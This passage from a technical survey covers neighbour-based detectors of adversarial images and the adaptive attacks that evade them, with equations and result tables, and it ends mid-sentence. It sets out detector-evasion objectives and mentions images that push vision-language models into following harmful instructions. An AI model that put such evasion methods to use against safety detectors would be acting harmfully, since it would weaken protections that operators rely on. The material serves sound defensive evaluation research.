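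The regression did very poorly when given every layer of the network, so the detector used only the last hidden layer. This seems to count against the idea that early layers reveal an attack. But the regression may have had too little data to use every layer. It trained on fewer than 700 clean images, and a 34-layer network with 100 classes could supply thousands of p-values per image.

In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues returned to training on clean data alone and treated each layer as a separate statistical test. At layer $\lambda$, they count the labels of the $k$ nearest neighbours and compare the counts $n_j$ with the proportions $\pi_j$ that are typical of clean images with the same predicted label:

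$$T_\lambda = \sum_j n_j \log \frac{n_j}{k \, \pi_j}$$

Suppose clean images that the network labels "6" typically have 40 sixes among their 75 neighbours at the first layer, but an attacked 5 has only 15. If the other nine digits count as one group, $T$ for the attacked image is $15 \log(15/40) + 60 \log(60/35)$, or about 17.6. An image with the typical 40 sixes gets 0. As the earlier example showed, DkNN's total could not reveal such an attack.

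The framework uses clean images to convert each layer's statistic into a p-value, then combines the p-values across layers. One way to combine them is Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. If the layers were independent, three p-values of 0.04 would give a combined value of about 0.004. But each layer works on the output of the one before, so the combined value exaggerates the evidence. A defender can correct for this by setting the final threshold on clean images. Raghuram and colleagues tested the framework on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 against five earlier detectors, and reported that it worked for both adversarial and unfamiliar images.

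### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the distances to the neighbours and ignore their labels. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) describes how many dimensions the data around a point appear to fill. Doubling the radius of an $m$-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$. So if 10 stored images lie within a certain distance of a point and 40 lie within twice that distance, the data there behave as though they had two dimensions. If the number rises from 10 to 1,280, they behave as though they had seven.

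The estimator uses the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ from the image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = \frac{k}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_k)}$$

If a point's four nearest neighbours lie at distances of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.7. Distances of 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give 10.5, because in a high-dimensional space most neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying them all by ten doesn't change it. Ma and colleagues show how LID differs from density by comparing a normal point with an adversarial one. Each has 50 neighbours at an average distance of 0.19, and both have the same kernel density, another common measure of crowding. The LID is about 1.53 for the normal point and about 4.36 for the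 adversarial one.

"Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality" proposes that attacked images have a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can change every pixel, which moves the image out of its class's low-dimensional manifold and into the space around it. The image's neighbours then come from several manifolds, which together span more dimensions than any one of them. In the paper's experiments, attacked images had a higher LID than normal ones, and the gap was wider at deeper layers.

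To build a detector, they proceed as follows.

1. Take a small batch of clean training images, such as 100.
2. Make an attacked copy of each image, and a noisy copy with random changes of the same size.
3. Run all three versions through the network and estimate each image's LID at every layer, using its nearest neighbours in the batch, for example 20 of them.
4. Train a classifier on these lists of LID values, with attacked images as one group and clean and noisy images as the other.

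The noisy copies keep the detector from treating harmless noise as an attack. Ma and colleagues tested the detector on three datasets and five attacks, and it generally did better than several earlier detectors. They used the attacks' default settings, which they note may not be the strongest.

Among 100 images from ten classes, only about ten share a given image's class, so its 20 nearest neighbours must include other classes even if the image is clean. The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimate probably measures how much closer an image is to one class than to the rest, rather than dimension. Suppose a clean image has ten neighbours at a distance of 1 and ten at 5, which gives an LID of 1.2. An attack that leaves the image between classes might change the distances to 3 and 5, raising the LID to 3.9. An attack that carries the image deep into the wrong class would again give distances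 of 1 and 5, and the LID would return to 1.2.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found a similar pattern. They varied the confidence margin, the lead that the wrong class's score must have, for CW and the elastic-net attack (EAD), which adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes. They trained the detector on the same attack and margin used in the test, which favours the defender.

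| Attack | Margin | MNIST AUROC | MNIST attacks caught | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0 | 89.2% | 58.6% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| CW | 20 | 78.6% | 36.8% | 83.2% | 43.2% |
| CW | 40 | 81.9% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 40.4% |
| EAD | 0 | 87.9% | 60.4% | 82.2% | 42.9% |
| EAD | 20 | 79.0% | 36.5% | 87.1% | 46.9% |
| EAD | 40 | 82.0% | 45.6% | 82.9% | 41.3% |

On CIFAR-10, raising the margin of the CW attack from 0 to 40 cut the share of attacks the detector caught by more than half. The detector missed most EAD images even at a margin of 0 and caught more than half only at a margin of 10, where it caught 60%, so the margin alone doesn't explain the misses. Even with an AUROC of 83%, the detector missed about 60% of the attacks, and Lu and colleagues don't give the corresponding false positive rate.

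The detector did worse when trained on all five margins at once, catching less than 45% of the images from each attack. That includes the CW images with a margin of 0, of which it had previously caught 89% on CIFAR-10. This would make sense if weak attacks raise the LID and strong ones lower it again, because a logistic regression gives each layer's LID a single weight and so can't treat both high and low values as signs of an attack.

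Lu and colleagues also tested the detector on adversarial examples made on a different network. It caught between 1% and 23% of these on CIFAR-10, but many of them hadn't fooled the classifier, so missing them did little harm. A fairer measure is the share of images that both fooled the classifier and went undetected. For EAD with a margin of 40, 31% of all the transferred CIFAR-10 images fooled the classifier, and 19% both fooled it and went undetected. On MNIST the figures were 98% and 68%.

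### Neighbours and influential training images

Cohen and colleagues compare an image's nearest neighbours with the training images that did most to produce its label. They identify these with an influence function, which estimates how much the loss on a test image would change if training had given the training image $z$ slightly more weight:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)^\top H_\theta^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

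Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A training image is helpful if giving it more weight lowers the loss on the test image, and harmful if doing so raises it. For a normal image, the most helpful training images tend to be near neighbours in the network's last hidden layer. Cohen and colleagues found that this match is much weaker for an attacked image.

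The NNIF detector finds the $M$ most helpful and $M$ most harmful training images for each input, with $M$ between 10 and 500. It then computes each image's rank among the input's neighbours and its distance from the input. NNIF trains a logistic regression on these ranks and distances, using equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so it also needs adversarial examples.

On CIFAR-10 images altered by DeepFool, an attack that takes a small step over the nearest decision boundary, the distances to the helpful images alone gave an AUROC of 99.79%. The ranks of the harmful images alone gave only 66.14%. All four kinds of information together gave 99.82%, so a defender could drop the regression and set a threshold on a single distance, as Cohen and colleagues suggest. The influence calculation is slow, so at test time they ran it on a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images.

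They compared NNIF with their version of DkNN, with LID, and with a detector by Lee and colleagues from 2018 that uses no individual neighbours. Lee's method summarises each class by its average representation $\mu_c$ and its spread $\Sigma$, and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

$$d(z) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

This distance gives more weight to a shift in directions where the class varies little. If a class has a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a shift of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first direction and 16 in the second.

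The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-34 network under six attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors. JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount. DkNN used only the network's last hidden layer, while the other detectors used all of its layers.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 87.8% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 96.9% | 86.8% | 85.2% |
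| CIFAR-10 | LID | 98.2% | 95.7% | 95.8% | 97.8% | 93.2% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | 99.8% | 99.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | NNIF | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% | 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | DkNN | 93.7% | 83.5% | 76.7% | 93.8% | 73.8% | 78.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | LID | 92.3% | 78.6% | 51.6% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mahalanobis | 99.9% | 96.4% | 62.1% | 74.4% | 78.5% | 62.9% |
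| CIFAR-100 | NNIF | 100.0% | 97.5% | 77.2% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 74.9% |

NNIF was never more than 2 points ahead of the Mahalanobis score on SVHN, and on CIFAR-10 it had a clear lead only against EAD, although Cohen and colleagues claim a large lead on most attacks. The methods differ more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. LID did no better than guessing there against DeepFool and EAD, which is consistent with its use of small batches. A batch of 100 images holds about one per class, so a clean image has hardly any neighbours of its own class. DkNN searches the whole training set, and its simple vote stayed close to NNIF against DeepFool and beat it against EAD.

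### Attacked images as neighbours

DkNN, LID and NNIF all compare an input with clean stored images. The latent neighbourhood graph, which Abusnaina and colleagues proposed in 2021, also uses stored adversarial images. It selects clean and adversarial reference images near the input in feature space and links them into a graph based on how close they are to each other. A graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each link, then uses the graph to classify the input as clean or adversarial. Training adjusts the linking rule along with the network.

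The detector therefore uses the pattern of the whole neighbourhood, including whether known attacks are close by, rather than a single summary number. Abusnaina and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, STL-10 (slightly larger photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet with six attacks, and reported better results than earlier detectors, including on attacks the detector hadn't seen in training. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the methods that widened detection to several kinds of attack. But the detector depends on its stored attacks, and a new attack could fall in a part of feature space that none of them cover.

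### Searching past queries

A neighbour search can also compare an image with earlier queries, as AdvQDet does. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing a compact representation of each account's queries and flagging the account when the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest predecessors is too small. This needs no adversarial examples, but a user who uploads consecutive video frames could trigger it, and an attacker can spread queries over several accounts. OARS, the 2023 method that strengthened the attacks in the AdvQDet tests, uses some early queries to learn how close two images can be before the system rejects one, then keeps its steps outside that distance. In those tests it often got past two query-history detectors newer than the 2019 one, but not past AdvQDet.

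### How neighbour scores rank against newer detectors

Wang and colleagues retested several of these detectors using ResNet-34 and the same datasets and image split as Cohen and colleagues. Their results show that detector rankings can be unstable. Against CW on CIFAR-100, Cohen and colleagues measured an AUROC of 93.8% for DkNN and 67.8% for LID, while Wang and colleagues measured 74.6% for DkNN and 99.3% for LID. Wang and colleagues may have run the attack with different settings or implemented the detectors differently. They probably copied their NNIF figures from Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results, which match to the decimal, and they report no NNIF figures for the newer attacks.

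Their own detector trains a small neural network on the outputs of five of the classifier's layers. It treats each layer's output as a word and the sequence as a sentence, then applies a method normally used to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Like LID and NNIF, it needs adversarial examples for training. Their comparison also includes BEYOND, which makes neighbours by altering copies of the input, then checks whether the copies keep the same label and a similar representation. The table shows AUROC for ResNet-34 against AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four strong attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

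| Detector | Signal | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DkNN | labels of stored neighbours | 83.2% | 79.1% |
| LID | distances to neighbours in a batch | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Mahalanobis | distance to the closest class | 98.6% | 92.2% |
| BEYOND | altered copies of the input | 95.6% | 92.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | network trained on five layers | 100% | 100% |

A network trained on whole representations beat every hand-designed score, though only on attacks like those in its training data. DkNN came last on both datasets and did worse on CIFAR-100, where it scored 67.3% and LID scored 95.0%. These figures suggest that a fixed neighbour statistic discards information a detector could use, though they don't measure how either kind of detector would cope with an attack designed to avoid it.

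Recent comparisons seldom include DkNN or LID. Yang and colleagues compare *FeatureLens* with two other methods. One measures how much effort it takes to mislead the classifier with a further attack. The other, HSGL, is closer to a neighbour search. It records which of the network's units are active for each image and groups images by how many of those on-off values they share. *FeatureLens* does not use the network. It trains a small classifier on 51 statistics computed from the image, mostly about fine detail and the direction of edges. When the attack was the same in training and testing, it labelled between 99.5% and 99.85% of images correctly, compared with between 98.1% and 98.9% for HSGL. A detector can apparently do as well on this kind of benchmark without using neighbours or internal representations.

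The Mahalanobis approach is still in use. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, apply it to adversarial images, machine-written text, watermarks and false statements. They object that Lee and colleagues assumed the same spread for every class and estimated it with ordinary averages, which a few bad reference images can distort. Their version lets the spread differ between classes and bases each estimate on the reference images that cluster most tightly. If it uses three-quarters of them, about a quarter of each class's reference images can be bad without making the estimates arbitrarily wrong. This protects the estimates from bad reference images but doesn't limit how an attacker can change the test image.

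### Unseen attacks and other networks

A detector that trains on adversarial examples may recognise only the attacks it has seen. Cohen and colleagues tested this by training each detector, using only the last hidden layer, on FGSM images and then testing it on the other five attacks. NNIF had the highest AUROC on every unseen attack except JSMA, where the Mahalanobis score did better on all three datasets.

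How much a detector's AUROC drops when it is tested on a different attack from the one it was trained on depends on the dataset. DkNN's results can be compared directly because it used the same layer in both experiments. Training it on FGSM instead of the test attack lowered its AUROC by at most 2 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC fell from 76.7% to 62.4% against DeepFool and from 78.4% to 62.7% against EAD. All the detectors generalised less well when they used every layer, possibly because the early layers carry signs specific to one attack, such as the large, even changes that FGSM makes, while attacks differ less by the last layer.

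A similar test in 2025 compared *FeatureLens* with competing detectors on FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet. HSGL's accuracy fell from over 98% on familiar attacks to an average of about 85% on unfamiliar ones, while the best version of *FeatureLens* averaged about 95%. A high AUROC may not mean high accuracy on a new attack. One version of *FeatureLens*, trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet, had an AUROC of 99.2% but an accuracy of only 86.2%. It still ranked attacked images above clean ones almost perfectly, but the threshold set in training was wrong for the new attack, and a defender who hasn't seen that attack can't know where to move it.

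The signal can also fail to transfer when the classifier changes. Two networks that do the same task may use their units differently, so a detector's weights and thresholds are of little use on another network. A neighbour-based detector also has to recompute the representations of all its stored images. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) aims to avoid building a new detector each time. Its detector summarises several layers of the classifier as points in a small graph and trains on the relations between them. For a new network, the method freezes the part that assesses the graph and trains only small modules that translate the new network's layers into a form this part can use. The old network processes the same images as a guide, and the size of each correction is limited.

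The tests of *GraphRectify* covered moving a detector from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, from ResNet-34 to ResNet-18, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, a network with a different design, on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. Unlike the other tests in this section, these used attacks that took the detector into account. Across all the experiments, *GraphRectify* had a higher overall AUROC than reusing the old detector unchanged or training a new one from scratch. Training from scratch remained competitive when there was very little data for the new network.

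All of these networks are small by current standards. *FeatureLens* avoids this problem because it does not use the classifier's internals. Yang and colleagues also tested it on altered images that lead vision-language models to follow harmful instructions, and it correctly classified 86.8% of clean and altered images at a perturbation budget of 16/255. A neighbour-based detector, however, gets its signal from the network it protects, and anomaly-detection tests with DINOv2 suggest that a larger network can make that signal easier to attack.

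## Do neighbour-based detectors survive attacks aimed at them?

An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool the classifier and also keep the detector's score in the normal range. This has rarely been hard, except on handwritten digits. Independent researchers defeated a detector based on feature-space density in 2017 and one based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) in 2018. The influence-function detector NNIF and the layerwise neighbour-count detector have so far held up in their designers' own tests, which probably used attacks that were too weak.

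### One objective for two goals

The usual approach adds a term for the detector to an ordinary attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, search for the image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x') + \ell_D(x')\big)$$

The first part keeps the change to the image small. The term $\ell$ falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class rises above the others, and $\ell_D$ falls as the detector's score approaches that of an ordinary image. The attacker finds a good value for the constant $c$ by trial and error.

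They also used a version that treats "adversarial" as one more class. The detector outputs a number $Z_D$ that is positive when it flags the image, and the extra class gets a score of $(Z_D + 1)$ times the highest ordinary class score. If the ordinary scores are 4, 7 and 2 and $Z_D$ is 0.5, the extra class has the highest score, 10.5. If $Z_D$ is −0.5, the extra class scores 3.5 and the image is assigned to the class that scored 7. Any standard attack that pushes the image into a chosen ordinary class therefore also gets it past the detector.

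An attack that adds together the goals of fooling the classifier and evading the detector can fail when the two conflict. Suppose the best direction for fooling the classifier is (1, 0) and the best direction for evading the detector is (−0.8, 0.6). If the attacker gives the detector twice the weight, the combined step is (−0.6, 1.2), which moves the image back towards its correct label. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) avoids this by pursuing one goal at a time and removing the part of each step that lies along the other goal's gradient. In the example, the detector step becomes (0, 0.6), which still helps evade the detector and barely affects the classifier. This attack cut the accuracy of four detection defenses to 0%, and the detectors flagged none of the attacked images.

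### Getting past a detector that has no gradient

A neighbour count has no usable gradient, but an attacker can replace it with a smooth function, as the sigmoid attack on DkNN does, or average over many nearby images. Tramèr and colleagues tested averaging on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense designed to leave attackers without a gradient. Each layer keeps only its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, a cut-off much like the one in a neighbour search. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the loss jumps.

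Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations of the image and followed the average for 100 steps. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for an ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained one.

The attacker can also ignore the detector's formula and imitate an image that the detector accepts. This means choosing a clean image $x_t$ from another class and using PGD to minimize

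$$\| z(x') - z(x_t) \|_2^2$$

where $z$ is the list of class scores. Papernot and McDaniel's guide-input attack does the same with the representation at a hidden layer. If the match at some layer is close, then everything a detector computes from that layer will also be close to its value for the clean image, including neighbour labels, neighbour distances and the Mahalanobis score. The attacker never has to differentiate the detector.

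Tramèr and colleagues used this attack on *The Odds are Odd*, a 2019 detector by Roth and colleagues that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the class scores shift unusually. Roth and colleagues claimed a 71.4% detection rate on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. After the attack matched the class scores, the detector flagged 17% of the attacked images, or 10% in a version that combines ten kinds of noise. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector flagged none, a lower rate than on clean images. Every attacked image fooled the classifier.

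An attack that matches features at a late layer does not have to match them at earlier layers, so a detector that uses the earlier layers might still detect it. Sabour and colleagues found early layers much harder to match. Tramèr and colleagues also expect the attack to work poorly on an adversarially trained classifier, where it is hard to reproduce the class scores of an image from another class.

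### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers who didn't know a detector was running, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew the method but not the trained detector. They used the CW attack, which has no fixed limit on how much it changes an image, so they measured the difficulty of evading a detector by the increase in the average L2 change.

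One of the ten, by Feinman and colleagues, is closely related to a neighbour search. It measures how densely stored images of the predicted class $t$ surround the input in the network's last hidden layer, $f$:

$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_t|} \sum_{s \in X_t} \exp\left( -\frac{\|f(x) - f(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

Each stored image near the input adds almost 1 to the sum used to compute the input's density, and each distant one adds almost nothing. The detector flags an input if its density is below a threshold. Carlini and Wagner describe the detector as effectively a nearest-neighbour classifier that uses a network to extract features.

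On CIFAR-10, this detector failed even against attackers who didn't know about it. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density than the original, meaning it was closer to stored images of the wrong class than the original was to those of the right class.

On MNIST, it did detect unaware attacks, so Carlini and Wagner built one to evade it. They first fooled the network, then adjusted the resulting image with the added penalty

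$$\ell_D(x') = \max\big( -\log \mathrm{KDE}(x') - \epsilon,\; 0 \big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the median of $-\log \mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images, so the penalty is zero once the image has a higher density than half of them. The images that passed the detector had an average change of 3.81, which is large enough for people to begin to notice, compared with 2.05 for images made to fool the network alone.

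The table compares this detector with others from the study. "Dropout" is a test, also by Feinman and colleagues, that switches off random units in the network and measures how much the network's output varies.

| Detector | Dataset | Unaware attacks caught | Mean change to fool the network | Mean change to fool both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
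| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Detector network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Density in the last hidden layer | MNIST | no rate given | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

High detection rates against unaware attackers didn't predict which detectors would be hard to evade. The extra class caught 98.5% of unaware attacks but raised the amount of change an attack needed by only 10%.

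The dropout results also show how easily a weak attack can make a detector look robust. Carlini and Wagner's first joint attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the images. They then changed the objective to the average loss over several copies of the network, each with different units switched off. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The density detector's 3.81 is similar in size to the changes that Sitawarin and Wagner later needed to make DkNN give wrong answers with high credibility. Evidence from neighbours in feature space therefore does limit an attacker on handwritten digits. But Carlini and Wagner warn against relying on MNIST. One detector in their study worked there because the border pixels of digit images are almost always black and ordinary attacks lighten them slightly. On CIFAR-10, the same test found no difference between clean and attacked images.

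### High-confidence images and local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues tried to evade their own LID detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the CW attack. The attack never succeeded, and they took this as evidence that the detector was hard to evade. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues instead that an attack with no limit on the size of the change to the image should eventually fool any detector, so complete failure means the search got stuck.

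LID's gradient describes only the distances to the image's current neighbours. The image may need different neighbours to look normal, and the gradient gives no information about them. The penalized attack produced images that the classifier labelled correctly or the detector still caught.

The 2018 paper therefore dropped the penalty and attacked the classifier alone, aiming for high-confidence wrong answers with a small L-infinity change. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255), the attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector passed 97% of the attacked images as benign, compared with 98% of unmodified images. The paper's summary table lists 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031, which is odd because a larger budget should not raise accuracy.

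This attack was not designed to lower LID. The result fits the earlier explanation that LID returns to normal once an image lies deep inside the wrong class. It also suggests that high LID is a by-product of certain attacks rather than a basic property of adversarial examples.

The tested detectors were trained on ordinary CW or FGSM images. The CIFAR-10 results of Lu and colleagues suggest that training on high-confidence images wouldn't be enough to protect them. Ma and colleagues had told the 2018 testers that they didn't intend LID as a defense, but later papers used it as a baseline detector.

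### Tests by the detectors' designers

Cohen and colleagues tested NNIF, which compares an image's neighbours with the training images that most helped the network label it. They gave the attacker the network, the training set and the detector's general method, but not its trained weights. They call this a white-box test, but it is closer to what Aldahdooh and colleagues call limited knowledge.

Their attack adds the following term to the CW objective:

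$$\ell_D(x') = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \| f(x') - f(x_i) \|_1$$

Here $f$ is the last hidden layer and the $x_i$ are the $M$ training images that were most helpful for labelling the original image. The evaluation used 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, attacked without a fixed budget, and measured how often each detector, using only the last hidden layer, correctly classified images as clean or attacked.

| Detector | Accuracy under ordinary CW | Accuracy under CW aimed at NNIF |
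|---|---|---|
| DkNN | 93.45% | 90.99% |
| LID | 91.43% | 89.74% |
| Mahalanobis | 90.70% | 92.29% |
| NNIF | 91.95% | 90.81% |

Cohen and colleagues conclude from the drop of about one point that NNIF is robust. If half the images were attacked and the results on clean images didn't change, the share of attacks caught fell by about 2.3 points.

The attack probably worked against its own goal, because the images that helped the network label the original correctly will mostly belong to its true class. Moving the altered image closer to them moves it back towards the right label. To look normal with a wrong label, it should instead be close to images that support that wrong label. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their term is a stand-in, used because they considered it infeasible to differentiate through the neighbour search. The sigmoid attack of the same year shows that a smooth substitute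 can work.

A better test would alter an image so that its last-layer representation matches that of a clean image from the wrong class. The two images would then have the same distances to every training image. This might still not evade the detector, because the influence calculation uses gradients for the whole network and could produce a different list of helpful images for the altered image.

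Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, designed a stronger attack for their layerwise detector. Their attacker knows the whole network but may not know the detector's threshold or which layers it uses. The attack replaces each neighbour's vote with a weight $h$ that shrinks smoothly with distance, then minimizes

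$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda \log \sum_{\lambda'} \sum_{n:\,c_n = c} h_{\lambda'}(x+\delta, x_n) - \lambda \log \sum_{\lambda'} \sum_{n:\,c_n = c'} h_{\lambda'}(x+\delta, x_n)$$

The sums run over layers $\lambda'$ and stored images $x_n$ with labels $c_n$. The true class is $c$, and the target $c'$ is the class the network ranks second most likely. The constant $\lambda$ weighs the neighbour terms against the size of the change $\delta$. As the objective falls, more of the nearby stored images belong to the target class and fewer to the true class.

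Raghuram and colleagues plot each detector's average precision, a summary of how many of its alarms are real across all thresholds, against the L2 size of the change to the image, rather than giving one detection rate before and after an attack of fixed size. Their detector did better than five others in almost all cases on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They also report performance at low false-alarm rates, which many detection papers leave out.

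However, the attack's objective adds up neighbours across layers, while the detector's score depends on whether each layer's counts are typical. In the earlier example, a typical 6 had 40 sixes among its 75 first-layer neighbours, and an attacked image with only 15 got a test statistic of 17.6. If the attack succeeded completely and all 75 neighbours became sixes, the statistic would rise to $75 \log(75/40)$, or about 47, and the image would look even less like a typical 6 at that layer. The detector's final score also considers how typical the image is of other classes, which could offset this, but the attack optimizes neither quantity. An attack on the actual score would aim for 40 sixes at that layer.

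Comparing detectors under an attack built for one of them can be misleading. An attack on neighbour counts doesn't target *The Odds are Odd*, which checks how class scores respond to noise. The score-matching attack had reduced its detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 0%, but it did better than the layerwise detector against the neighbour-count attack on SVHN.

### What a convincing test requires

Testers need a specific claim to attack, one that states the dataset, the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends giving the attacker at least the network's design, the training method and the ability to submit queries. It also argues against limiting the attacker's computing time, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defense more robust.

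The attack also needs a suitable objective. Tramèr and colleagues call an objective *consistent* if a higher value always means a stronger attack. They found an inconsistent one in the attack Yin and colleagues used to test their own defense, which has an adversarially trained detector for each class. One version of the defense predicts the class whose detector gives the highest score. The attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but raising every detector's score by the same amount also raises this objective and leaves the prediction unchanged.

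Another version uses a separate classifier and checks only the detector for the predicted class, so the designers' attack needlessly targeted the other detectors too. Tramèr and colleagues chose a wrong class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then raised only that class's detector score. They repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%. For the version without a separate classifier, a similar attack cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

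Several checks can reveal that an attack is too weak:

- It should do clearly better than an attack that ignores the defense.
- It should succeed every time if the attacker can change the image without limit.
- A larger budget should help it.
- Attacks that don't use gradients shouldn't beat it.

Mixup Inference, a 2020 defense that averages predictions over blends of the input with other images, added little protection against an attack aimed at it. With an adversarially trained network, its designers reported almost the same accuracy under their adaptive attack as under an attack that ignored the defense (about 57% and 63.4% for the strongest base network). Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD through the whole defense and cut accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the network had without it.

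Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector report at least its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, test it on more than MNIST, and release the code. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors they studied because those had no public code. Even a test that follows this advice can't prove that no better attack exists. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each one has to suit the defense.

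### Where this leaves each detector

On CIFAR-10, attacks that weren't designed to evade the density and LID detectors still defeat both. On MNIST, an attack must change images more to get past the density detector, but it still succeeds. Sitawarin and Wagner independently tested DkNN's credibility score on MNIST. Their attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, but many attacked images still passed a threshold on the score.

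The evidence that NNIF and the layerwise detector survive attacks aimed at them comes from their designers' own tests. NNIF's test is unconvincing because the attack aimed at it did barely better than an ordinary CW attack. The layerwise detector's test is stronger, but it should be repeated with an attack on the detector's own score.

No attack in Cohen and colleagues' comparisons or in Wang and colleagues' AutoAttack test targeted the Mahalanobis score or the logistic-regression version of DkNN, so those rankings provide little evidence of which detector would be hardest to evade.

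Newer detectors still use the same kind of signal. *GradID* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of the gradients of the network's loss with respect to its weights, partly from distances to the two nearest neighbours. It assumes that natural and adversarial images differ consistently in this dimension. High-confidence adversarial images, which defeated LID in 2018, would be an obvious test of this assumption.

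### The defenders' replies

A detector that can be evaded is useful only if evading it requires a visible change, more time or more queries. In the 2017 results, evading the density or dropout detector on MNIST took nearly twice the change. On CIFAR-10, the dropout detector raised the necessary change about fivefold, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals to a person. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

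Some of these attacks work without full knowledge of the defense, which weakens the argument that real attackers rarely have it. The attack on LID needed no knowledge of the detector, and the attack on the density detector needed little. When the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker had only the other 5%, the attack succeeded on MNIST with the same average change. In a test of the extra-class detector, the attacker and defender trained networks on separate halves of the data. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 when there was no detector. Keeping the classifier secret therefore increased the change the attacker needed much more than adding a detector did. This is evidence for keeping the network secret, but it gives little support for relying on a secret detector.

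Defenders can also train the detector on attacks designed to evade it. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) treats this as a contest in which the attacker changes the image to raise the detector's loss and the defender adjusts the detector's weights to lower it. It uses PGD to approximate the attacker's part. Yin and colleagues' adversarially trained detectors kept some of their accuracy under Tramèr and colleagues' attack, unlike the detectors in the 2017 study.

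Retraining would help a neighbour-based detector only if the statistics it uses still differ between clean and attacked images. LID and NNIF feed a few neighbour statistics into a logistic regression, so retraining can only change the weights on those statistics. If an attacked image has the same neighbour distances as a clean one at every layer, no choice of weights will separate them, and the defender would have to change the features.

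## Can a network be trained so that its neighbours are harder to fool?

Researchers have tried to reshape a network's features in two opposite ways, by mixing the classes together in the hidden layers and by pushing them apart. Both have produced gains, but most of the robustness in the experiments comes from adversarial training.

### Measuring how mixed the classes are

Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measure entanglement, the degree to which a layer mixes the classes, with a formula that Salakhutdinov and Hinton introduced in 2007. For a batch of $b$ examples with representations $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the loss is

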